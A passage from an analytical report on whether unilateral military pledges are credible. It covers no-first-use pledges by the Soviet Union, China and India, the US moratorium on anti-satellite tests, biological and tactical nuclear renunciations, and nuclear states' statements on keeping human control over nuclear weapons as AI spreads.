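The best evidence for the Soviet pledge comes from Hines's interviews with retired Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials, which he began in 1990. They said the military had relied on pre-emption in the 1960s largely for technical reasons. Crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to fit the warhead, so a force that waited for an attack would probably have lost most of its missiles before it could fire them. By the mid-1970s the launch time had fallen to about a minute, so the Soviet Union could fire after detecting an attack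 but before the enemy's warheads landed. Its planners came to prefer this option.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile lost whatever willingness they had to fight a nuclear war. During a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that a simulated American strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then handed him a button to order retaliation. General Andriian Danilevich, who was present, recalled that Brezhnev's hand shook and that he repeatedly asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The General Staff's analysts were also coming to doubt that they could win in Europe by using nuclear weapons. In a model from the early 1970s, using even 2 per cent of the available weapons halted all operations for two days.

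By the late 1970s Danilevich was directing work on a plan to reach the Rhine with conventional forces alone. Soviet troops were to capture most of NATO's tactical nuclear weapons in the first few days, before the allies could agree to use them, while the SS-20s deterred NATO from escalating. The no-first-use pledge fitted this plan, since a side that expects to win without nuclear weapons gains if neither side uses them. NATO had no reason to find the pledge reassuring, because even a sincere promise could form part of a plan to overrun West Germany.

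Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had given up strategic pre-emption by 1980. Viktor Surikov, a senior figure in missile research, told Hines that the General Staff never truly accepted the idea of waiting to be hit, because it doubted that its command system would survive. Hines concluded that in a crisis, particularly under weak political leadership, the military would not have ruled out pre-emption.

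Retired generals have an interest in remembering themselves as cautious, and Hines tried but failed to get access to the defence ministry's archives for the years after 1960. Some contemporary evidence supports the generals' account, though. An Afghan colonel who attended the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975 copied down its lectures, which were not intended for a foreign audience. They rule out strategic pre-emption but leave it open on the battlefield and within Europe. The policy Brezhnev announced also seems to have been taking shape well before his pledge. In January 1975, a Soviet military journal that was then closed to the public stated that the armed forces were under political instructions not to use nuclear weapons first.

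Western sceptics were right about pre-emption, but those who assumed that Moscow wanted an early nuclear war were wrong. Some American officials avoided this mistake without relying on the pledge. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and Harold Brown, his defense secretary, both told Hines that they had expected the Soviet Union to prefer a conventional war in Europe. Brown reasoned from the military balance that the Soviet Union might not win a conventional war but would never lose one, so it had little reason to escalate. Brzezinski relied on a gut feeling. Only the first Reagan administration judged that the Soviet Union would respond to a limited nuclear strike with hundreds of weapons.

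The Soviet General Staff sent the party's Central Committee findings that nuclear weapons would achieve little in battle, but the Committee rejected them and ordered the modernisation of nuclear forces in Europe to go ahead. NATO could photograph the new missiles, which misleadingly suggested that Soviet planners expected more from nuclear weapons than they did.

Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. Tests in the mid-1960s showed them that a ground explosion up to a kilometre away could wreck a missile silo, and they assumed that American scientists knew this too. Satellite pictures then showed that American silos were close together and had relatively thin covers. The General Staff concluded that the missiles were not built to survive an attack and must be meant for a first strike. Internal Soviet documents called them first-strike weapons for the next two decades,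 regardless of what Washington said about deterrence.

In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact adopted a new doctrine that included the no-first-use pledge. *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987), an internal East German report on the doctrine, listed the pledge alongside promises not to attack unless attacked and not to claim other states' territory. In November 1993 Russia, whose conventional forces were now much weaker than NATO's, dropped the Soviet pledge in a new military doctrine. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, compares that doctrine to NATO's during the Cold War, since both relied on the threat of first use to make up for weaker conventional forces. The pledge had lasted as long as it suited the military balance, and Moscow faced no obvious penalty for withdrawing it.

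### China's pledge and the force behind it

China pledged on 16 October 1964, the day it first tested a nuclear weapon, that it would never be the first to use one at any time or under any circumstances. It has since repeated the pledge, which has now lasted more than five times as long as the Soviet one.

For most of that time, China's small nuclear force made its pledge easy to believe. China built perhaps two hundred warheads when the superpowers had tens of thousands, and it normally stored them apart from its missiles. As late as the 1990s, it had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States, and crews had to fuel them before launch. A Chinese first strike would have destroyed a few American cities but left almost the whole American arsenal able to retaliate. American planners could therefore discount a first strike without trusting the pledge, which they could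 not do with the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

Storing warheads separately from missiles also helped make China's pledge credible, because an enemy might destroy the missiles before crews could arm them. A government planning to strike first would have been unlikely to accept that risk for decades. But China could still have used a weapon first against a weaker neighbour if it had time to prepare, so India had less reason than the United States to be reassured.

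### American doubts and Chinese replies

Four doubts recur in American assessments. They differ in quality, and the later ones rest on firmer evidence.

For years the Pentagon, in its annual reports on the Chinese military, questioned whether a nuclear strike on territory that China claims as its own, above all Taiwan, would count as first use. It raised the same question about a demonstration shot or a burst at high altitude. Chinese officials reply that the pledge has no geographical exception, and the 1964 wording supports them, since it rules out first use "under any circumstances". Beijing could nevertheless have settled the matter by naming Taiwan.

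Another doubt concerns conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American strike on conventional launchers might destroy nuclear ones by accident. In 2005 General Zhu Chenghu, who taught at China's National Defence University, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American missiles hit its territory. The foreign ministry said that he was speaking for himself. Officially the pledge still applies if China's nuclear forces are hit by conventional weapons, but Chinese strategists have been reluctant to say so plainly, because that might invite such an attack. Their reason is sensible, but it implies that China gains something from an enemy's doubts about its promise.

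China's nuclear build-up is harder to reconcile with its pledge. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s. In 2021 outside analysts used satellite photographs to identify three new fields with more than 300 missile silos. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 estimated that the stockpile had been in the low 600s through 2024 and would pass 1,000 by 2030. In July 2026 China fired a missile into the Pacific. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, said the launch highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

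Beijing replies that a small force cannot guarantee retaliation against a country with accurate conventional missiles and growing missile defences. This argument has become stronger since January 2025, when President Trump announced the large expansion of air and missile defences now known as Golden Dome. A country that plans to fire only second must rely on the warheads that survive a first strike and get through the defences, so it may need more warheads than a country that plans to fire first. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads could not disarm the United States, whose stockpile is about 3,700. But they would make a limited first strike in a regional war less suicidal, because China could keep a large reserve to deter the American response. The build-up is therefore weak evidence that China intends to break its pledge, but it removes much of the physical constraint that gave outsiders reason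 to believe the pledge.

The last doubt concerns launch on warning, which raises a milder form of the problem of Soviet pre-emption. The Pentagon says that China is working towards the ability to fire on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science argued that this would be consistent with no first use, provided that China had confirmed the enemy's launch. The argument is sound if the warning is correct, but if it is false, China will have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it had not. The posture also requires crews to keep some missiles armed in peacetime, so the warheads for those missiles could no longer be stored separately.

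China responds that the other nuclear powers should make the same promise. It circulated a draft treaty on mutual no first use among the five recognised nuclear powers in January 1994. In July 2024, in a working paper for the NPT's review process, it again proposed a treaty or, failing that, a joint political statement. The United States has not accepted the offer, and Beijing has since brought its demands on nuclear policy into talks about AI. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China repeated its no-first-use pledge and said that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires. It gave no number of warheads, so outsiders could not check its claim about force levels against the pledge.

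The United States faces a difficulty with the proposal similar to NATO's in 1982. It has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, both within reach of China's large conventional forces, and its allies might think a no-first-use treaty weakened that promise. A treaty would also fail to address the four doubts unless it defined first use and let inspectors see how each side stored its warheads. Such inspections would require far more openness than China has ever accepted.

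Nothing comparable to the Soviet interviews exists for China, so any judgement about whether Americans were right to disbelieve its pledge is provisional. Until about 2020, their disbelief seems to have been mostly habit. China's nuclear force could not have carried out a useful first strike against the United States, and sixty years of practice showed no sign that China was preparing one. American analysts now have better grounds for doubt, because armed missiles and warning systems give Chinese leaders options they did not have before, but those grounds still concern only what China could do.

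### India's pledge and its exceptions

*India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* traces official Indian statements of the policy back to at least 1994, when New Delhi proposed to Pakistan that both renounce first use. India adopted the pledge for itself after its 1998 nuclear tests but narrowed it in January 2003, when it published a summary of its doctrine that kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. India could therefore use nuclear weapons against a state that had not used them, which a strict no-first-use pledge would forbid.

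Indian officials have since loosened the policy further in public statements. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, but said that this was his personal view. In 2019 Rajnath Singh, then defence minister, said that India had kept to the policy so far but that what it did in future would depend on the circumstances. *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* goes further and argues that India might well strike first in a crisis, and that fitting warheads to missiles in advance would enable it to do so.

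Pakistan has never matched India's no-first-use pledge. Like NATO in the Cold War, it relies on nuclear weapons to offset its rival's larger conventional forces. India's own statements give Pakistan fair reason to distrust the pledge, whatever part old enmity also plays. India is no more trusting of China. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has sometimes dismissed the Chinese pledge, as *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* notes, although his own government makes much the same one.

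### What moved opinion

The best evidence on whether adversaries believe no-first-use pledges is historical, because the survey experiments on audience costs asked about threats and military interventions instead. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) compared how adversaries received the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. It found that an adversary believes such a pledge only if it already has fairly good political relations with the state making it, or if that state's military has no ability to strike first. When relations were hostile, even a latent ability to strike first was enough to produce distrust.

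The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm a rival with a statement, because either condition would reassure the rival without a pledge. Storing warheads apart from missiles is the easier condition to meet, because a government can do it alone and start immediately, whereas good relations need the rival's cooperation. Russia and China had that cooperation in September 1994, when they promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, less than a year after Russia withdrew its general no-first-use pledge. By then they had largely settled the border dispute that brought them close to war in 1969.

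Consistency over decades appears to have mattered less to rivals than changes in a state's forces. China has kept the same wording through every change of leader, which gives its pledge a record that the Soviet one lacked. Yet American doubts grew as soon as China's forces changed. A long record probably helps mainly by giving outsiders time to see whether a state's weapons and training match its pledge.

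Prior hostility influenced judgments partly by shaping how analysts handled evidence. Hines, who spent much of the 1980s in or near the American intelligence community, recalls that most of his colleagues had already decided what Moscow wanted and then searched the evidence for signs of it. Those who saw an aggressor and those who saw a nervous defender attacked each other, but they were even fiercer toward anyone who pointed out that the evidence was ambiguous. His colleagues believed that Soviet generals would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Hines tried to correct that belief by stressing how seriously the generals prepared for conventional war, but some officials took his point to mean that Moscow was planning to start one.

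Rivals have even less evidence for checking a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch than they had for checking China's no-first-use pledge, because they could at least count China's silos in satellite images.

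## What earlier unilateral renunciations achieved

In April 2022, the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and 37 other states had joined the pledge by January 2025. This pledge is much easier to check than one about launch procedures or stored warheads, because radars in several countries can track the fragments of a destroyed satellite and the missile's path shows who fired it. The United States gave up far more when it renounced biological weapons in 1969 and most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, but outsiders could check much less of what Moscow did in response.

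### The Russian test and the American pledge

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet spy satellite, with a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile, a ground-launched weapon that flies to its target without first entering orbit. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* reports that US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and that the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody. The count later passed 1,800, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, and in June 2022 the station had to dodge some of the debris.

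China had destroyed one of its own satellites in the same way in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019. Debris from collisions at lower altitudes falls sooner because thin air drags it down. China's test, at about 865 kilometres, produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. India's test produced hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece was still in orbit after three years. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit, so most of what remains probably comes from the Chinese test.

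On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). The commitment had no time limit and did not depend on what other countries did, though she asked them to match it.

The U.S. pledge covers only destructive testing of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It still allows the United States to fire a missile at an empty point in space, and *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (Panda and Silverstein, 2022) notes that tests against such simulated targets could still help to develop a weapon. Russia had run tests like this, without creating debris, before November 2021. The pledge also does not cover weapons that wait in orbit, lasers, jamming or cyberattacks. The United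 States may still build and keep direct-ascent missiles, and may even use them in a war.

The pledge's terms are clear and specific by the International Law Commission's standard, unlike those of the Lima line. But a vice president's office does not by itself give her authority to bind the state, so anyone arguing that the pledge has legal force would have to show that the president had authorised her to do so. Congress has not given the pledge legal force either, so any administration can drop it. Members of both houses introduced resolutions supporting the policy in December 2022, but these lapsed with that Congress, and the Lowy Institute found no later bill to make it law.

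### How the pledge spread

Canada made the same promise in May 2022, New Zealand in July, and Germany and Japan in September, followed by the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. Switzerland and Australia joined in October and France in November. Nine countries had followed the United States by 7 December, when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on every state to make the commitment. The General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) records 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

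The resolution is not legally binding, but most of the national pledges came after it. Lithuania, for example, co-sponsored it and then issued its own pledge, as the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Lithuania commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests* explains. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counted 34 countries besides the United States. The Secure World Foundation counted 37 by January 2025, and the Lowy Institute still put the total at about three dozen in October 2026, so growth has more or less stopped. Only about a quarter of the governments that voted for the resolution have made the pledge themselves, which is another reason not to treat a vote as a pledge.

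The choice of subject helped the US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests. For years diplomats had struggled to agree on what counts as a weapon in space, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. According to the Stimson Center, the United States was often on the defensive in UN votes until it and its allies began to judge behaviour instead of trying to classify objects. A missile test that leaves a cloud of wreckage can be recognised without a definition of a space weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". In the test set out earlier, this puts d, the chance of discovery, close to 1.

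Most countries also gave up little by joining. Lithuania and most of the others on the list have no missile that could hit a satellite, but all of them depend on satellites that debris could destroy. They would gain nothing by breaking the promise and might lose by it, so their pledges are believable but give a rival almost no new information. France and Japan are more interesting cases. Panda and Silverstein had urged Washington to concentrate on friendly countries with the expertise to build such a weapon quickly, and named both of them, along with India. France and Japan joined within eight months, but India, which has run a test, has not joined.

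Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has made the pledge. No state is known to have run a destructive test since November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone. The four countries ran one test each between 2007 and 2021, or roughly one every four years overall. If tests came at random at that rate, a gap as long as the one since the April 2022 pledge would occur about 30% of the time.

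### Why Russia and China refused

Since 2008 Russia and China have promoted a draft treaty that would ban weapons in orbit. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that voluntary rules had failed to stop the weaponisation of space. He also criticised countries that practise "selective arms control" while allowing weapons in orbit, according to *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The same day the Russian foreign ministry proposed that states accept a legal obligation not to place any weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

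The United States has long argued that the draft treaty does not properly define a weapon in space and has no robust means of verification, according to *Space security governance* (Raju 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute. Panda and Silverstein add that Russia and China promote a ban on force against objects in space but refuse to acknowledge that ground-launched missiles are space weapons.

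The way Washington announced its pledge gave them a further grievance. The White House mentioned Russia's 2021 test and China's 2007 test, but not the American test of 2008 or India's. In *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in August 2026, Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju argue that naming only some of the countries responsible deepens the divisions at the UN. They recommend that future proposals mention every country that has run a test.

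The pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests is narrow, as critics complain, but that does not explain the refusal to join, since a government could make this promise and still demand a treaty. China would probably lose little by joining, because it has already shown that it can hit a satellite and is putting many more of its own into low orbits, where debris would endanger them. It may have refused more because it does not want to endorse an American agenda, especially one that does not restrict orbital missile defences. Given this possible motive, analysts should read less into China's silence than they otherwise would.

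### Did it cost Washington anything?

Sceptics of the pledge can point out that the United States had already shown it could do what it was renouncing. In 2008 it destroyed a failed reconnaissance satellite with an SM-3, a ship-launched missile defence interceptor. Panda and Silverstein say the moratorium largely formalised American practice since then. Korda and Raju write that Washington would almost certainly not have issued the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt an enemy's satellites in wartime.

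A missile that can carry a warhead 2,000 kilometres across the earth can usually lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres, high enough to reach many military satellites. Satellites follow predictable paths, so they are easier to hit than missiles, which may arrive at any time surrounded by decoys. Successful tests of missile interceptors, which are still permitted, therefore give American planners some confidence that the interceptors could also hit a satellite.

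The 2022 American moratorium on anti-satellite tests still has drawbacks. A Pentagon planner might object that a weapon nobody may test against a real target is hard to trust, and that a future president may want the option back after a surprise from Russia or China. This argument carried more weight in the 1980s. Moscow announced a moratorium on launching anti-satellite weapons in 1983, and in 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held off. The following year Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, which stood in the way of an anti-satellite missile his administration was developing for launch from an F-15 fighter. By 2022 the Pentagon had no such programme to protect and strongly supported the moratorium, because debris from tests would hamper its own satellites.

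The objection is therefore right that a rival could infer almost nothing from the promise about whether the United States would accept painful restraint, since it had little wish to run these tests. But the promise still gave a reason to rely on American conduct, as did the promise of the weakly tempted government in the earlier example. The pledge also spread more easily because it demanded little. A text that obliged every signatory to scrap its interceptors would have required a real sacrifice from Washington, and it is hard to imagine Japan signing it, since Japan relies on the same SM-3 for its own defence.

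The Lowy Institute's commentary finds that each side proposes limits that serve its own interests. Washington offers to restrict missile tests, which it hardly needs, while Moscow and Beijing offer a ban on weapons in orbit, which would stop the American missile defences they fear. Anyone drafting a narrow pledge should expect rivals to see it as self-interested, and should not present it as proof of wider restraint.

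### The moratorium in 2026

The Trump administration has not withdrawn the pledge but has stopped promoting it. In its statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, the United States (2025) called for non-binding measures in space but did not mention the pledge. In July 2026 its delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour and again left the pledge out. A Pentagon official had warned Congress in May 2025 against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards" that limit American freedom of action. The official was not speaking of this pledge in particular, and the Pentagon's view on making it law is not publicly known.

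Weapons that the pledge never covered have meanwhile become public knowledge. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the air force, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) describes this as the first US acknowledgment of deploying weapons in space. Meink did not say whether they worked by impact, jamming or some other means. In late October China tested a weapon fired from a satellite for the first time, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Trevithick and Altman's *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026) says that anonymous sources told Reuters the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. Trump said "We test weapons in space" when he was asked about the Chinese test.

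None of this breaks the American pledge, and the Chinese test would have been allowed even if Beijing had joined. Golden Dome, the American missile-defence plan, may open a larger gap because it includes interceptors based in orbit. If the United States tested one by destroying a satellite, it would create the debris that Harris called dangerous without breaking the pledge, because the interceptor would not have ascended from Earth. Korda and Raju propose extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, wherever the weapon starts. The original wording won quick support because it named a single method, but it also left states free to reach the same result by another method.

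### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, even for retaliation, and confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and in 1971 Nixon converted part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the weapons programme, to cancer research.

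Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack well enough. They also worried about proliferation. Biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, so by showing that they worked, the United States might have taught poorer countries how to threaten it. Nixon endorsed a British proposal for a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection system.

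The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and medicines, and used it to develop weapons. The convention came into force in March 1975, with the Soviet government as one of its three depositaries. Biopreparat and its military counterparts eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

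Soviet officials appear not to have believed Nixon. Kanatjan Alibekov, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues took the announcement as cover for a hidden American programme. They could point to the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, since developing an anthrax vaccine requires much of the same equipment as developing an anthrax weapon. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, reported that the FBI had used double agents to pass Moscow false information about continuing American work on biological weapons. This may have strengthened the suspicion, but how far it influenced Soviet leaders is unclear. Soviet biologists were also pressing them to exploit genetic engineering, and might have received funding whatever Nixon did.

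For a time, the Americans underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. They had little firm evidence about Soviet laboratories, and they accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention even though it would not give them more. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government asked about it the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

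The United States did end its programme, but Nixon's pledge could not convince Soviet leaders of this. They themselves broke a formal treaty for well over a decade without the other side obtaining proof. In terms of the earlier model, d was low, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons valuable, so they had good reason to sign and cheat. Nixon's decision was still reasonable for a government that considered the weapons unnecessary, which gave up little that it wanted and helped produce a ban that most states seem to have kept.

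### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

After hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against an enemy's homeland, spread across its republics. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, so on 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Gorbachev to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

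Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises and added nuclear mines and some air-defence warheads to the list. In January 1992 Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed and extended these commitments, saying Russia would eliminate a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for air defence and tactical aircraft. Together these statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

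The United States removed its tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and foreign bases by the middle of 1992, except for aircraft bombs it kept in Europe. It dismantled its last nuclear artillery shells in 2003. All the Soviet tactical weapons in the other republics were back in Russia by May 1992, which dealt with Bush's most urgent fear. Russia later said it had cut its tactical stockpile by three-quarters.

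Nobody outside Russia could confirm that figure. Neither government had declared how many tactical warheads it started with, and estimates of the Soviet total ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000. The initiatives did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. Satellite images can show a missile launcher leaving a base, but not whether a warhead in a bunker has been dismantled. By funding secure railway wagons and storage sites, the United States learned something about how Russia moved and guarded its warheads, but not how many it destroyed.

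In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives were goodwill gestures, not obligations. By then, Russia's weakness in conventional forces had led it to drop its no-first-use pledge and given it more use for tactical nuclear weapons than Gorbachev had expected in 1991. Russia had finished withdrawing these weapons to its own territory in 1992, but in 2023 it announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus.

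The initiatives worked best when both governments wanted the same thing. Bush was giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and Gorbachev had as much reason as Bush to fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. The main advantage of acting without a treaty was speed. Moscow answered in eight days. The lack of a treaty became a problem later, when the shared interest faded and the two governments had no agreed numbers or inspectors to establish what each had done.

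| Renunciation | Visibility of breach | Cost of keeping the pledge | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive missile tests against satellites, United States, 2022 | Very high; radars detect the debris and the launch identifies the state responsible | Low; the United States had hit a satellite in 2008 and can still test its interceptors in other ways | 37 other states by January 2025, but not China, India or Russia |
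| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Very low; weapons work can hide inside medical and defensive research | Low in Washington's view, because it relied on nuclear deterrence; high in Moscow's | Most states joined the 1972 convention; the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, United States and Soviet Union, then Russia, 1991–92 | Moderate for withdrawals from ships and foreign bases; very low for the storage and destruction of warheads | Low for both at first; it rose for Russia as its conventional forces weakened | The Soviet Union within eight days; Russia confirmed and extended the promises but probably did not carry all of them out |

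## What nuclear-armed states have declared about AI and nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. Seven of the nine have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons in some form, starting with Britain in June 2022. Russia was the last of the seven, in May 2026, if one counts only statements that name nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea appear to have made no such statement.

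Most of the wording in the table comes from the inventory that the Arms Control Association keeps.

| Date | Who and where | Words | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2022 | United Kingdom, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy promise about its own weapons; a later government can replace it |
| August 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, working paper for the NPT review conference | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint policy promise; did not need the conference's approval |
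| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions | Executive policy; a later administration can change it |
| 2 May 2024 | United States, State Department official Paul Dean, online briefing | "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" | Appeal to others; no new commitment |
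| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the endorsers, Seoul summit on military AI | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" | Political text that affirms a principle |
| 24 October 2024 | United States, framework issued with a presidential memorandum | Forbids agencies to use AI to remove "a human 'in the loop'" | Order to federal agencies, without waivers; a president can revoke it |
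| 16 November 2024 | China and the United States, presidents' meeting in Lima | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirms a need; undertakes no obligation |
| 9 April 2025 | Pakistan, reply to the UN Secretary-General | "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon States to endorse" | Supports a principle; no explicit promise about its own weapons |
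| By 11 April 2025 | Russia, reply to the UN Secretary-General | Human control is "an important constraint" on weapons with AI | Statement of position; does not name nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Official policy paper; calls this essential but does not name nuclear weapons in the sentence |
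| February 2026 | India, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Promise by a senior official, not a minister |
| 2 March 2026 | United Kingdom, defence minister of state Luke Pollard, answer to a parliamentary question | Repeats the promise of June 2022 | Ministerial statement of policy |
| May 2026 | Russia, national report to the NPT review conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Official description of its own practice |
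| May 2026 | United States, national report to the same conference | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" | Executive policy; a later administration can change it |
| November 2026 | China and the United States, presidents' meeting in Shenzhen | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (paraphrase) | Known from the US treasury secretary's television interview; not specific to nuclear weapons |

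The General Assembly asked for governments' views in December 2024, which the Arms Control Association gives as the date of Russia's first statement. But the UN did not send out the request until 12 February 2025, and it published the replies that arrived by 11 April.

Most of these statements are weak by the International Law Commission's standard because the speaker's office does not by itself give authority to bind the state. An Indian foreign secretary is the foreign ministry's senior civil servant, so anyone who wanted to hold India to Misri's statement would have to show that the government had authorised him to bind the country. Biden himself signed the October 2024 memorandum, but he addressed it to American agencies, not to other states.

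The statements also differ in what they commit states to do. Britain, France, the United States, India and Russia have described what they do or will do, while China has said what is needed and Pakistan has supported a principle. Any of the seven could probably abandon its position without breaking a clear legal obligation.

### Britain, France and the United States in 2022

The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body. In early 2021 it recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

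Britain was the first government to make such a pledge. In a short passage on deterrence in its defence AI strategy, it promised that people would keep political control of its nuclear weapons, but it did not rule out using AI in its strategic systems. It warned that AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but said that better modelling might also reduce miscalculation.

Six weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the working paper *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 1 August. The paper is dated 29 July. It lists nine measures to reduce nuclear risk, and human control is the seventh. The sixth concerns keeping weapons safe from accidents and unauthorised detonation, and another nearby concerns procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information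 and consider courses of action" in a crisis.

The three governments introduced the promise in their paper with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", presenting it as existing practice rather than a new concession. The paper does not mention AI. Later readers have treated it as the founding text of AI pledges because the promise plainly rules out handing the decision to a machine, whether or not the machine uses AI.

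Russia was also unlikely to join the paper, because the three Western governments used the opening paragraph to condemn its invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". They presented the paper as a way of carrying forward a joint declaration from January 2022, before the invasion, in which the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

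In October 2022 the Biden administration included a version of the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The review replaced "human control and involvement" with "a human 'in the loop'" and specified that the relevant decisions were those made by the president to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

### How other states followed

For almost two years, no other nuclear-armed state joined the United States, France and Britain. The United States had included the promise in the first version of its declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but dropped it from the revised version, which other states began endorsing that November. Dean made his appeal in May 2024. The Japan Times reports that he called the American position a "clear and strong commitment" and added that France and Britain had made the same one.

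Pakistan came next, by endorsing the text of a summit on responsible military AI that South Korea hosted in September 2024. The text's nuclear passage repeated the 2022 working paper almost word for word. The Arms Control Association records endorsements by the three Western powers and Pakistan but none by China, India or Russia.

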